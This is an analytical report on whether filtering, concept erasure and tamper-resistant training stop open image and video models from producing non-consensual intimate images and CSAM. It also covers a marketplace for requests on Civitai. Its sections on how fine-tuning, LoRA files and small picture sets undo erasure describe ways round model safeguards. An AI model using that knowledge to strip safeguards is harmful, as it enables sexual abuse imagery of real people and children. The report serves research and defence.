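| Safeguards added after training | Nothing for any model |
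| Tests for sexual content | An account for Cosmos; the same email about CogVideoX |
| Tests after harmful fine-tuning | Nothing for any model |
| Staged release | Nothing for any model |
| Licence terms against NCII | Five models, including Stable Video Diffusion |

Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and got one reply, the email about CogVideoX. They read only English-language reports, so they may have missed Chinese ones, and a developer may take a precaution without writing about it. The licence terms don't seem to have achieved much. Two sections of Stable Video Diffusion's licence prohibit NCII, but that model still came up most often in the sexual forums.

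For a model released after 2023, it is hard to dispute that misuse was foreseeable. It is less clear whether filtering the training data would have prevented it. Alibaba states that it scored all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtered it, yet people use Wan for sexual video more than any other open model. The filter may have been weak, or modifiers may have put back what it removed. Outsiders can't tell, because Alibaba did not answer questions about it. If modifiers restored the content, a developer can take the recommended precaution and still release the open model people use most for sexual video.

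A developer may also object that filtering its training data is pointless while Wan and Stable Diffusion 1.5 remain available. Kamachee and colleagues respond by citing research on piracy. Removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find it. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a modest obstacle might stop some of them. But the analogy is imperfect because filtering hinders the person who modifies the model. Once one skilled modifier has got past the filtering and shared the result, teenagers can use it without facing that obstacle.

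### Measuring the effect of unsafe training pictures

Nobody can isolate the effect of training data by comparing two released models, because other things differ between them too. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *No Safe Dose* by training the same image model repeatedly and changing only the pictures. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux and supplied some of the computing power for the study. The company has an interest in how people judge filtering, though the results are not especially flattering to it.

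The team started with 7.94 million pictures that other image models had generated. Software classified 1.2% of them as unsafe, in nine categories that included nudity, sexual content, violence and weapons. The team trained one version of the model without the unsafe pictures and others with extra copies of them. It then gave each version 10,000 descriptions, 90% of them meant to produce unsafe images, and used the software to classify the results.

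| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

This is good evidence that unsafe training pictures cause unsafe output. Much of the effect comes from the first small share of unsafe pictures. Raising that share from zero to 1.2% added about four percentage points to the rate of unsafe output, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A developer who removes only half of the unsafe pictures from a heavily contaminated dataset may therefore gain very little.

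The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. When the team put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of one million instead of eight million, the unsafe share of the output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The training data affected nudity and sexual content more than any other category, presumably because a model must have seen such things to draw them. With harmless descriptions, every version produced about 1% unsafe pictures, so somebody looking for nudity would notice the difference but an ordinary user would not.

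These percentages cover all nine categories, and the researchers could not lawfully have tested for CSAM, so the figures don't measure rates of NCII or CSAM.

The 16.6% in the top row is more surprising. A stricter filter that removed every picture flagged by any of four classifiers lowered the figure only to 13.6%. Training the model on filtered pictures from the web instead of generated ones raised it to 23.1%. Too few unsafe pictures had slipped through to account for this. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model assembles unsafe pictures from parts it learned from safe ones.

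### How a model combines what it learned separately

To be useful, an image model must be able to combine things that never appear together in its training data, such as a cat and a spacesuit. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with a harmless example in *Position*. They trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none that showed both. The models could still produce blonde people wearing glasses, provided the training data contained enough examples of each.

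*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studies how this ability develops, using a simple artificial task. A diffusion model first memorises its training examples and then learns to produce combinations increasingly different from them. Its success rate on a combination is roughly the product of its success rates on the parts. A model that gets each of two features right half the time will get both right about a quarter of the time. If it improves to 90% on each, it will get both right about 81% of the time. Combinations can therefore seem impossible for much of the training and then appear suddenly.

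Removing CSAM from the training data is not enough to stop a model from producing it, because a model that has learned what children look like and what pornography looks like may be able to combine the two. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of how developers filter image datasets, makes this point. The same applies to NCII, except that nudity is the only component a releaser can remove from the training data, because the victim's face usually comes from photographs the abuser supplies.

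To prevent a model from being used to make CSAM, a releaser could remove either pornography or pictures of children from its training data. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and the non-profit group All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), Creţu, Kireev and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children works. Because experiments with CSAM would be illegal, they substituted pictures of children wearing glasses.

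The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children in a dataset. The best one found 93.9% of them, so using it to filter a dataset of several billion images would still leave millions of pictures of children. They then trained models with the same design as Stable Diffusion 1 on two datasets, with and without the pictures of children that the software had found. Human raters judged the results.

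Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty as the number of attempts a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest number n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The filtered models needed 12 attempts on one dataset and 9 on the other, so more than a fifth of individual attempts still succeeded. This is hardly a barrier, since a home computer can make a picture in seconds or minutes. The filter's one large effect was to raise the average apparent age of the children from about 7 to about 15.

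Fine-tuning removed most of the filter's limited protection. After 16 minutes of fine-tuning, a filtered model needed at most one more attempt than an unfiltered one, and the children in its images looked only about three years older. When the researchers adapted the models to depict one particular child, the filter made no measurable difference.

A better detector of children in training images wouldn't stop fine-tuning from teaching a model what the filter removed. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could not have seen it. No description they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 out of 100 attempts to generate the character wearing glasses succeeded. They conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training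 data give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

"None" is slightly too strong, because the filter still gives some protection against people who download the base model and don't fine-tune it. Glasses are also an imperfect stand-in for CSAM, because they are small and common, and the researchers acknowledge that CSAM may be harder for a model to produce. But a motivated group needs only one member who can fine-tune, so the conclusion is roughly right for the organised offenders described by the IWF.

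Fine-tuning can weaken a filter even when the modifier means no harm. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on attractive pictures that all four classifiers considered safe. The fully filtered model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The other models also got worse, but by less, so the filtered model lost much of its lead. Its lead over the model trained on the original 1.2% mixture was about four points before fine-tuning, and their figures imply that it was little more than one point at most afterwards. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the model better at drawing everything.

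### Why filtering held up better in language models

The most encouraging evidence on filtering training data comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining data. Their stricter filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects.

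The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The protection held up well through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, although harmless pictures did damage in the image experiment.

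*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites this work while discussing image models, as evidence that well-chosen training data makes a model harder to tamper with. There are reasons to doubt this extrapolation. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good material to fine-tune on, and note that the biology dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Sexual pictures are free and plentiful, so someone modifying an image model doesn't have this problem.

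Whether filtering works may also depend on what the model has to learn. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. Nudity doesn't fit neatly into either category. It resembles knowledge because a model must have seen unclothed bodies to draw them well. But bodies look broadly alike, so a fairly small set of pictures probably teaches a model most of what it needs, while facts about viruses have to be learned one at a time. Kamachee and colleagues are rightly more cautious, and write that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects fine-tuning in diffusion models.

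### What filtering costs lawful users

A releaser could prevent most of this abuse by removing people from the training data, but few illustrators or advertisers would want the resulting model. OpenAI's researchers removed people from the training data of an early model called GLIDE, and Creţu and colleagues report that it then produced no images of people, harmful or harmless.

Narrower filters also remove more than they should. The best child detector wrongly flagged 35% of pictures that had no child in them. When applied to a dataset in which about 7% of the pictures showed children, it discarded 27% of the pictures. Models trained on the rest drew mothers who looked older. On one of the two datasets, they also had trouble drawing playgrounds and tended to make women look like paintings. Kale and colleagues mention medical pictures of children as another lawful subject that is hard to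 separate out. A filter for sexual content also disadvantages some lawful users, including adults who want erotic pictures of invented people.

Friedrich and colleagues, on the other hand, found no measurable loss of quality. The two findings are compatible, because Friedrich's team removed only 1.2% of the pictures and relied on standard scores that average over thousands of images, which can miss damage to a few subjects. Creţu and colleagues also used a score of this kind, and in most cases it showed no significant change even though the pictures of playgrounds had got worse.

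A careful filter for nudity may therefore remove fairly little of the training data. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of faster image models, used a cut-off of 0.2 on LAION's score and kept over 90% of the pictures in one LAION collection. Version 2.0 had trouble because its filter was much too strict about people in general. Companies may be most afraid of losing users, since those who dislike a filtered model can keep using an older one or switch to a competitor's.

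### What releasers now tell the public

Black Forest Labs is among the more forthcoming companies. In the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, an image model from November 2025, it states that it filtered the training data for several categories of not-safe-for-work content and for known CSAM, with help from the IWF. In a statement of 24 February 2026, Black Forest Labs (2026) explains that it wants to prevent users from "combining lawful features into an unlawful composite image", a reason that matches the research on combination. It also describes further training to suppress certain concepts, which is a separate safeguard.

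Outsiders have little evidence to check these statements against. The European Open Source AI Index found no list of data sources for FLUX.2. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, a card for a smaller model in the family, marks as undisclosed the amount of training data and the methods used to collect and label it. The company's general *Training Data Disclosure*, revised in June 2026, mentions a proprietary mix of data and steps to filter out harmful and illegal content. In its August 2026 summary for the newer FLUX 3, Black Forest Labs lists "safety filtering" and the removal of duplicates among the steps it took with public datasets.

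Alibaba's single sentence on filtering Wan 2.1's training data mentions scores for sexual content but gives no cut-off or estimate of how much the filter missed. Stability AI has disclosed less over time. For Stable Diffusion 2, it named the dataset, the detector and the cut-off. Its technical report on SDXL gave no details about sexual content, and Kamachee and colleagues found nothing on the subject for Stable Video Diffusion.

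Companies have an obvious reason to disclose less about their training data. Thiel could search LAION-5B for CSAM only because anyone could download its list of image links. A company that keeps its data secret doesn't risk outsiders finding such material there, whether or not the data is any cleaner. Kamachee and colleagues say more generally that developers who volunteer information attract criticism that silent competitors avoid.

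Researchers can still test the finished models. Friedrich and colleagues gave their descriptions to 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, but the share showing nudity stayed flat. They take this as a sign that developers have been filtering out nudity but not other subjects. This evidence is indirect, and an average over 17 models may not hold for any particular one.

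For CSAM, even this kind of test is mostly unavailable. Kale and colleagues point out that United States law forbids developers and independent researchers from generating CSAM, even for a safety test. Hotlines such as the IWF are allowed to hold illegal images but not to test whether a model can produce them. Police forces are allowed to run such tests, but they often lack the money or expertise. As a result, almost nobody who is able to check a company's claim that its filtering helps to prevent CSAM is allowed to do so.

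## Can a released model be built to resist harmful fine-tuning?

A released model can be built to resist harmful fine-tuning, but only up to a point. A developer can alter a finished image model so that it rarely produces nudity, and researchers have found ways to make that change survive light retraining. Nobody has yet shown that an image model can withstand someone skilled and determined to undo the change. This makes it hard to blame a company for leaving out a protection that wouldn't have worked.

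### Erasing a concept from a finished model

A developer has to filter training data before training the model, and retraining takes a lot of computing. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the processor time for training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 hours. The paper proposes concept erasure, which uses much less computing because it only trains a finished model a little further, so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content. The proposed method, Erased Stable Diffusion, needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no pictures of it.

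The method reverses the way a diffusion model normally follows a description. On each pass, the program gets two estimates of the noise in the half-formed picture, one that takes the description into account and one that ignores it. The difference between them is the description's contribution, and the program exaggerates it to make the picture match. To erase a concept, Gandikota and colleagues freeze one copy of the model and train a second copy to push the other way. When the second copy receives the unwanted concept, its noise estimate should match this target:

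target = e(x, t) − η[e(x, c, t) − e(x, t)]

Here e is the frozen model's noise estimate, x the noisy picture, t the stage of noising, c the unwanted concept and η (eta) the strength of the erasure. The square brackets contain the concept's contribution, which the minus sign reverses. Suppose the frozen model's estimate at one point in the picture is 0.5 without the concept and 0.8 with it. The concept contributes 0.3, so the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 when η is 1, and 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 when η is 3. The second copy learns to respond to the word "nudity" by steering the picture away from nudity.

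To derive the formula, the researchers divide the original probability of each picture x by P(c|x)^η, where P(c|x) is the original model's probability that the picture shows the concept. This makes pictures that clearly show the concept less likely relative to the rest. Bayes's rule, which relates P(c|x) to the probability of the picture given the concept, turns this division into the difference in the brackets.

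The result also depends on which weights the developer changes. Changing only the layers that connect the text to the picture removes a concept mainly when the description names it. That is suitable for removing a particular painter's style. To remove nudity, Gandikota and colleagues changed the other layers, because many descriptions that lead to nude pictures never mention nudity.

They tested the result with 4,703 descriptions from a standard set that tends to produce inappropriate pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts, and the erased version produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, with its filtered training data, produced 417, so on this test a cheap edit did better than expensive retraining. Stronger erasure removed more nudity but damaged unrelated pictures, which the researchers measured by how often a classifier recognised the ordinary object they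 had asked for:

| Strength (η) | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Erasure can also be superficial. After the researchers erased churches from the model, its pictures often lost the crosses but kept the buildings. The classifier still detected a church in 54.2% of the pictures, compared with 73.8% before the erasure.

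Gandikota and colleagues claimed that erasure makes a model's weights safe to distribute, because even a user who has the weights cannot get around it. But they tested the edited model only with text prompts and did not fine-tune it. Their claim is roughly right for people who download a model and only prompt it, but it turned out to be wrong for people who modify one.

### How erased concepts come back

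Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and then briefly fine-tuned each resulting model on pictures of the missing object. A classifier recognised the object in 1.3% of generated pictures before the fine-tuning and 45.5% after it. The rate after fine-tuning ranged from 2% for cassette players, which the original model already drew poorly, to 91% for parachutes.

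*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model from which Van Gogh's style had been erased recovered it within 100 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Training the erased model in that style was about as easy as training an ordinary one. Sexual content also returned quickly in the paper's tests.

Fine-tuning on harmless pictures can have a similar effect. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, took models that other teams had made safer and fine-tuned them for 200 steps on pictures of things like characters and art styles, from two public collections. They then gave each model prompts meant to draw out sexual content and ran a nudity detector on the resulting pictures. The detector flagged 36.0% of the pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

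| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on DreamBench++ | After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

AdvUnlearn was the safest of the three before fine-tuning, but it was less safe than Erased Stable Diffusion after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. A developer who tests a model only before fine-tuning could therefore choose the wrong safeguard.

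*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reports the same problem and notes that it also affects companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. In either case, a hobbyist who wants better drawings of dragons could end up with a variant that produces nudity much more readily, and might publish it without noticing the change. It would be odd to put all the responsibility on the hobbyist, because the original releaser is in a better position to know that its safeguard is fragile and could at least say so.

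There are two explanations for this fragility, and both may be true. The first is from Li and colleagues, who suspect that ordinary erasure makes a model safe only at one exact setting of its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights slightly, and the nearby settings may be unsafe. They show mathematically that, if the change is small and random, a developer should look for a region where the measure of harm is flat. A model can look just as safe before fine-tuning if it sits where harm is low but rises steeply nearby, so testing it only at its released weights would miss the difference.

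Abdalla and colleagues examine the network's internal layers instead. The layers that produce a model's output contain at least as much information about a concept as the output does, and they can contain more. Erasure may suppress the concept in the output but leave much of the underlying knowledge in place, so that fine-tuning only has to reconnect that knowledge to the output.

*HOSE* (2026), which presents a newer erasure method, calls external filters and cleaned training data "surface-level patches", but the same criticism applies to most erasure methods that researchers have tested this way.

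### Training against simulated attacks

If fine-tuning is the threat, a developer can rehearse it before release. Tamper-resistant training repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material, checks how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original so that the next attack works less well. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

L_ordinary(θ) − λ · L_harmful(θ′)

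where θ′ stands for the weights that result from harmful fine-tuning that starts at θ. Each L is a loss, the average error in the model's noise estimates. A low ordinary loss means that the model still draws landscapes and portraits well. A high harmful loss means that it is bad at drawing the harmful material, even after the attack. The constant λ sets how much ordinary quality the developer will give up for resistance.

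This is a two-level problem because one optimisation sits inside another. The inner optimisation simulates a modifier fine-tuning the model to lower the harmful loss. In the outer one, the developer chooses starting weights θ from which that fine-tuning will work badly. The developer then discards the attacked copies and publishes θ.

It is hard to work out how a small change to the released weights θ affects the fine-tuned weights θ′, because each step of fine-tuning depends on the one before. An exact calculation would have to track the whole sequence, which would take far too much memory. Each method therefore uses a shortcut, and the simulated attacks are usually much shorter than real ones.

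Zheng and Yeh's method, IMMA, was an early version for image models. It approximates each simulated attack with a single step of fine-tuning and changes only the layers that connect text to pictures. The same fine-tuning brought erased objects back in 45.5% of pictures without IMMA and 2.2% with it. But the share of recognisable pictures of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. This may be partly because IMMA's objective has no term for ordinary quality, and the method relies on leaving the other layers unchanged to preserve it.

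IMMA's benefit was smaller for nudity. Zheng and Yeh fine-tuned a nudity-erased model on 50 pictures containing nudity and used a detector to count the exposed body parts in its output. Without IMMA, the fine-tuned model produced about 60% fewer than the original Stable Diffusion, and with IMMA it produced about 80% fewer. IMMA halved the count, but even without it the attack had restored less than half of the original level.

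Zheng and Yeh also tried to stop models from learning a particular new object from four to six photographs, which is technically much like making a likeness variant. The protection was weaker here. With one of the three fine-tuning methods, the protected model learned two of the ten objects slightly better than the unprotected one. Even a stronger version would require the developer to name each concept in advance, which is possible for nudity but not for every person someone might want a fake picture of.

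### Protecting the rest of the model

Abdalla and colleagues designed GIFT to do less damage than IMMA. It alternates between training on safe pictures and making the model worse at harmful ones. It also pushes the signals that harmful pictures produce in the model's inner layers toward random noise, to destroy the knowledge that erasure leaves behind. Unlike IMMA, it does not simulate a particular attack.

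The test on sexual content used 40 pictures, divided between the defence and the attack, and checked results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. The protected version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced noise or failed pictures when prompted for sexual content, but could still learn harmless subjects. Kamachee and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a model can resist 2,500 steps of harmful fine-tuning.

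That attack is long by the standards of this research, but it is also weak, because the attacker had fewer than 40 pictures and a real modifier can collect thousands. Abdalla and colleagues also present this result as sample pictures rather than a rate, so it is hard to compare with others. In their Van Gogh experiment, GIFT blocked the style for about 600 steps. After that, the model began to copy its training pictures, though it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject.

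Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge other limits. GIFT protects against one concept at a time, needs a representative set of unsafe pictures, and may degrade safe pictures that look similar to unsafe ones. For nudity, these would presumably include swimwear, medical pictures and much classical painting. Harmless training usually weakens a safeguard, but they found that a further round of training on a harmless description made the model more resistant, which they can't yet explain.

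Li and colleagues' method, ResAlign, has the most detailed published numbers of the three image methods. It reduces harmful output directly and also penalises any increase in harmful ability that simulated fine-tuning causes. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that fine-tuning ends close to where it began, so the program can work out the effect of changing the starting weights from the end point alone. Each simulated fine-tuning run lasts 5 to 30 steps and uses a random combination of pictures and training methods, including LoRA.

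After the harmless fine-tuning described earlier, the detector flagged 1.9% of the pictures from ResAlign's model on one collection and 6.9% on the other, less than a third of the rates for Erased Stable Diffusion. ResAlign's rate stayed low over 500 steps. Picture quality declined slightly, with the score on a standard measure rising from 16.9 to 18.2 (lower is better). The training took about an hour on one graphics processor, so developers of models this size would have little reason to object to the cost.

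Varying the simulated attacks made the biggest difference. With a fixed set of pictures and fixed settings, the flagged share after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ was 18.3%. Varying the pictures reduced it to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well reduced it to 1.9%. This kind of defence therefore depends heavily on how well the developer guesses what people who modify the model will do.

ResAlign can make a model produce distorted, mosaic-like pictures in response to unsafe descriptions and related ones, a drawback that the quality score doesn't measure. Li and colleagues tried gentler versions that produce a sensible picture instead, but these were less safe. In one version, the share of pictures flagged was 6.1% before fine-tuning and as high as 11.8% afterward.

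Most of Li and colleagues' tests concern people who weaken a safeguard by accident. They also mixed sexual pictures into the fine-tuning data, and every model became less safe as the proportion rose. When a fifth or more of the pictures were sexual, most of the competing methods were nearly as unsafe as the original model. ResAlign remained much safer, but its protection was incomplete. Li and colleagues say that perfect resistance is very difficult and may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the model the missing content as a new subject, and diffusion models learn new subjects well from a few examples.

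They also fine-tuned the protected model on a collection of faces. It learned the faces almost as well as ordinary Stable Diffusion did, and the detector flagged only 0.5% of its pictures in the sexual-content test. This is what the safeguard should do for a developer whose customers want portraits, but it also means that people can still make likeness variants, and may be able to combine them with a sexual-content file if somebody makes one that works.

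### What language models add

The most thorough testing has been on language models. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to resist relearning knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their method, TAR, first applies an ordinary safeguard and then trains the model against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. The objective has the same two parts as above:

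λ₁ · (average of L_resist(attack(θ))) + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The average covers different simulated attacks. L_resist is low when the model still lacks the harmful knowledge after an attack. L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text well and its internal signals stay close to their values before this training.

Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, which is also the basic idea behind IMMA. The model learned to produce an enormous error in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. They then trained the model to be as uncertain as possible about its answers, and it eventually resisted the entire simulated attack. A developer who had checked only the first few steps would have thought the original version worked.

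They then tried up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and measured success with multiple-choice questions on which guessing gives 25%. On biology, the undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before any attack and 35.2% on average afterwards, whereas the best of the other safeguards ended at 61.3%. On the chemical and cyber questions, the model with TAR averaged 27.1% and 28.6% after the attacks, close to guessing.

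TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points on average, a loss few companies would accept in a flagship product. It was also much less effective at making the model refuse harmful requests. After fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it.

TAR did well at keeping specialised knowledge out of a model, but poorly at stopping a model from using abilities it still had. O'Brien and colleagues suspected a similar divide in their work on filtering text. An image model that can still draw bodies, skin and swimwear has most of what it needs to draw nudity, so it may be closer to the second case. This is a guess, because nobody has run the same comparison on image models.

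### How far to trust the tests

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that small changes to the test can overturn a claim that a model resists harmful fine-tuning. They want each developer to claim resistance only to the kinds of attack it has examined closely.

TAR's own results support this. The safeguard was less reliable against fine-tuning methods that need less compute, such as LoRA, and against some training settings that differed from those in the simulated attacks. A weakness to LoRA would be serious for image models, since four-fifths of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai were LoRA files.

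Tamirisa and colleagues respond that a developer can fix such gaps by adding the successful attack to those simulated in training and training the model again, and they demonstrate that this can work. That is a good answer for a model that a company runs on its own servers or has not yet published, but it is much weaker after release, because the developer can't recall the old copies.

An average over 26 attacks is useful for comparing safeguards, but someone modifying the model can try several methods and keep whichever works best. If 25 attacks fail completely and one fully restores the harmful capability, the safeguard has failed despite its excellent average.

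Later tests of IMMA show that results can depend heavily on who runs the test. Zheng and Yeh found that it helped an erased model resist relearning nudity. Abdalla and colleagues found that IMMA alone blocked sexual content but left the model bad at learning anything else, while IMMA combined with erasure neither blocked sexual content nor preserved safe learning. Li and colleagues adapted IMMA to their own test and measured flagged shares of 7.5% and 13.2% after harmless fine-tuning, better than ordinary erasure but worse than ResAlign. Abdalla's and Li's teams were each promoting their own method. The results for GIFT and ResAlign described here also come from the teams that invented them, and those methods may not fare much better than IMMA when others test them.

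Companies have told the public even less. None of the ten video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues examined reported any test of this kind.

### When one success can be copied

All of these experiments measure how hard it is for one person to remove a safeguard. But most users of a modified model didn't modify it. Suppose, with invented figures, that removing a safeguard costs $500 in computing and labour. One modifier pays this, uploads the result, and 10,000 people download it. The cost per user is

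$500 ÷ 10,000 = $0.05

If removing a safeguard costs $500 and 10,000 people use the modified model, the cost per user is $0.05, which is less than the $0.06 that the cheapest nudification websites charge for a single image. If better research made the safeguard a hundred times as expensive to remove, the modifier would have to spend $50,000, but the cost per user would still be only $5.

Even this average is a little misleading, because users usually pay nothing and the modifier bears the whole cost. That cost prevents a harmful fine-tune only if nobody is willing to pay it. A bill of $50,000 would put off nearly every hobbyist, but a business selling images at six cents each would take in that much after about 833,000 images, ignoring its other costs. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023,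 so the larger ones might consider the expense worthwhile.

The number of people who try also matters. Let p be the chance that any one skilled person removes the safeguard and shares the result, and let m be the number of such people. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If 500 skilled attackers each have a 1% chance of defeating a safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. To bring that below 10%, each attacker's chance would have to be less than about 1 in 4,750. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In reality, people in these communities exchange advice, which probably makes the safeguard more likely to fail.

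Once someone removes a safeguard from published weights and shares the modified model, others can use it without repeating the work. The safeguard therefore has to prevent that first shared removal, or at least delay it for as long as the model is worth misusing. Making removal moderately difficult helps much less than it would if every user had to defeat the safeguard separately.

Strengthening a safeguard also helps only up to a point, because a modifier won't spend $50,000 on breaking one model if an unprotected model does the job nearly as well for free. Tamper resistance is therefore most valuable in a model that is clearly better than every open alternative, as a leading video model might be. If a protected image model is only slightly better than the unprotected ones already available, most abusers would use one of those instead.

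The same arithmetic gives a reason to remove modified files quickly. If a site deleted the file in the example after 100 downloads and no copies spread elsewhere, the cost per user would be $5. Making the safeguard a hundred times as expensive to remove would have the same effect on cost per user, but deleting the file early is probably much easier.

### Whom each protection stops

Concept erasure substantially limits what a novice can generate by downloading the base model and typing a request. In Gandikota and colleagues' test, it removed about five-sixths of the nudity. The protection lasts only until the novice finds a variant in which somebody has undone the erasure, but it is still stronger than a removable external filter.

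ResAlign is the most promising method for people who fine-tune a model with no bad intentions. It kept the flagged share below 9% on every image model in the main tests, including SDXL and two popular community variants. Starting from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose training data was filtered, didn't clearly help. Its flagged share reached 7.8% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, compared with 6.9% for version 1.4.

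No published method has been shown to stop a skilled modifier who has plenty of sexual pictures and several days. GIFT and ResAlign would probably slow such a person down and perhaps reduce picture quality. That may deter some of them, but it takes only one to share the result. The evidence doesn't support a company's claim that its open-weight image model is safe because the company has erased nudity from it.

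Much of what matters most for NCII remains untested. These image experiments used Stable Diffusion and its descendants, not the newer Flux models or video models such as Wan. Kamachee and colleagues say the same algorithms apply equally well to video, but note that most research so far is on still images. The experiments also tested images generated from text, not edited photographs. A safeguard that reliably prevents nudity when a model generates a whole scene might not work when an image-editing model only has to fill in a body.

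## What do the sites that host models do about harmful versions?

A model hub can delete a harmful variant from its own pages, which the original releaser usually can't. Civitai and Hugging Face, the two hubs that researchers have studied most, have done so late and unevenly. Civitai now bans every model that depicts a real person, but only because it needed payment companies to work with it. Hugging Face has removed some variants after journalists reported them, but in the summer of 2026 it still hosted similar ones, along with demos that could digitally undress the person in a photograph.

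### Civitai's market for requests

By November 2024, Civitai had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month. Its rules then allowed model variants that depicted real people but prohibited sexual pictures of those people, a ban Civitai could enforce only on its own pages.

Civitai also let users pay each other for models and pictures. A buyer described what they wanted, added example pictures and offered a reward in the site's virtual currency, and other users competed to supply it. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, dated 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. They call this 14 months of data, though the dates span more than 15.

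Buyers asked for a LoRA file in 2,984 requests and for a finished picture in 1,475. A LoRA file is more useful to the buyer, who can keep generating pictures of the same subject and pass the file on. The average reward was only $6.00 for requests rated not safe for work and $5.30 for the rest, though some buyers also arranged payments outside the system.

Ghosh and colleagues classified 48% of the requests as not safe for work. The weekly share passed half in September 2024 and kept rising. The category is broad because it mostly follows Civitai's own ratings, which cover partial nudity and graphic violence. One example picture with such a rating was enough for a request to count. OpenAI's moderation software flagged sexual content in 23% of the requests that had pictures (1,092 of 4,704). It flagged milder pictures less often than Civitai did, so the 48% is better evidence of demand for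 adult material in general than of demand for explicit sex.

The researchers found 323 requests to depict a real person, 289 of them targeting women. On some of these pages, Civitai displayed a notice saying it allowed only non-sexual pictures and non-commercial use. The person depicted could use the notice to ask for the page's removal, but only if they knew the page existed.

| Requests to depict a real person | Non-sexual | Sexual |
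|---|---|---|
| Total | 299 | 24 |
| Targeting women | 266 | 23 |
| Targeting men | 30 | 1 |
| Share of pages with the notice | 85.6% | 58.3% |

The lower figure comes from only 24 pages, ten of which had no notice, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Adding the notice to those ten pages would not have achieved much, because a sexual request for a real person already broke the rule in the notice and Civitai needed to delete the request.

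The count of 24 is probably too low. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to find requests for real people, but the model rejected explicit pictures, so for those requests they gave it only the title and description. The 299 non-sexual requests may matter more, because someone who wanted non-consensual intimate images could request an ordinary likeness variant, pay a few dollars and add the sexual content themselves.

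There was also no way to check consent. In four cases the buyer claimed to be the person in the pictures or that person's spouse. One buyer made the claim only after other users had questioned the request.

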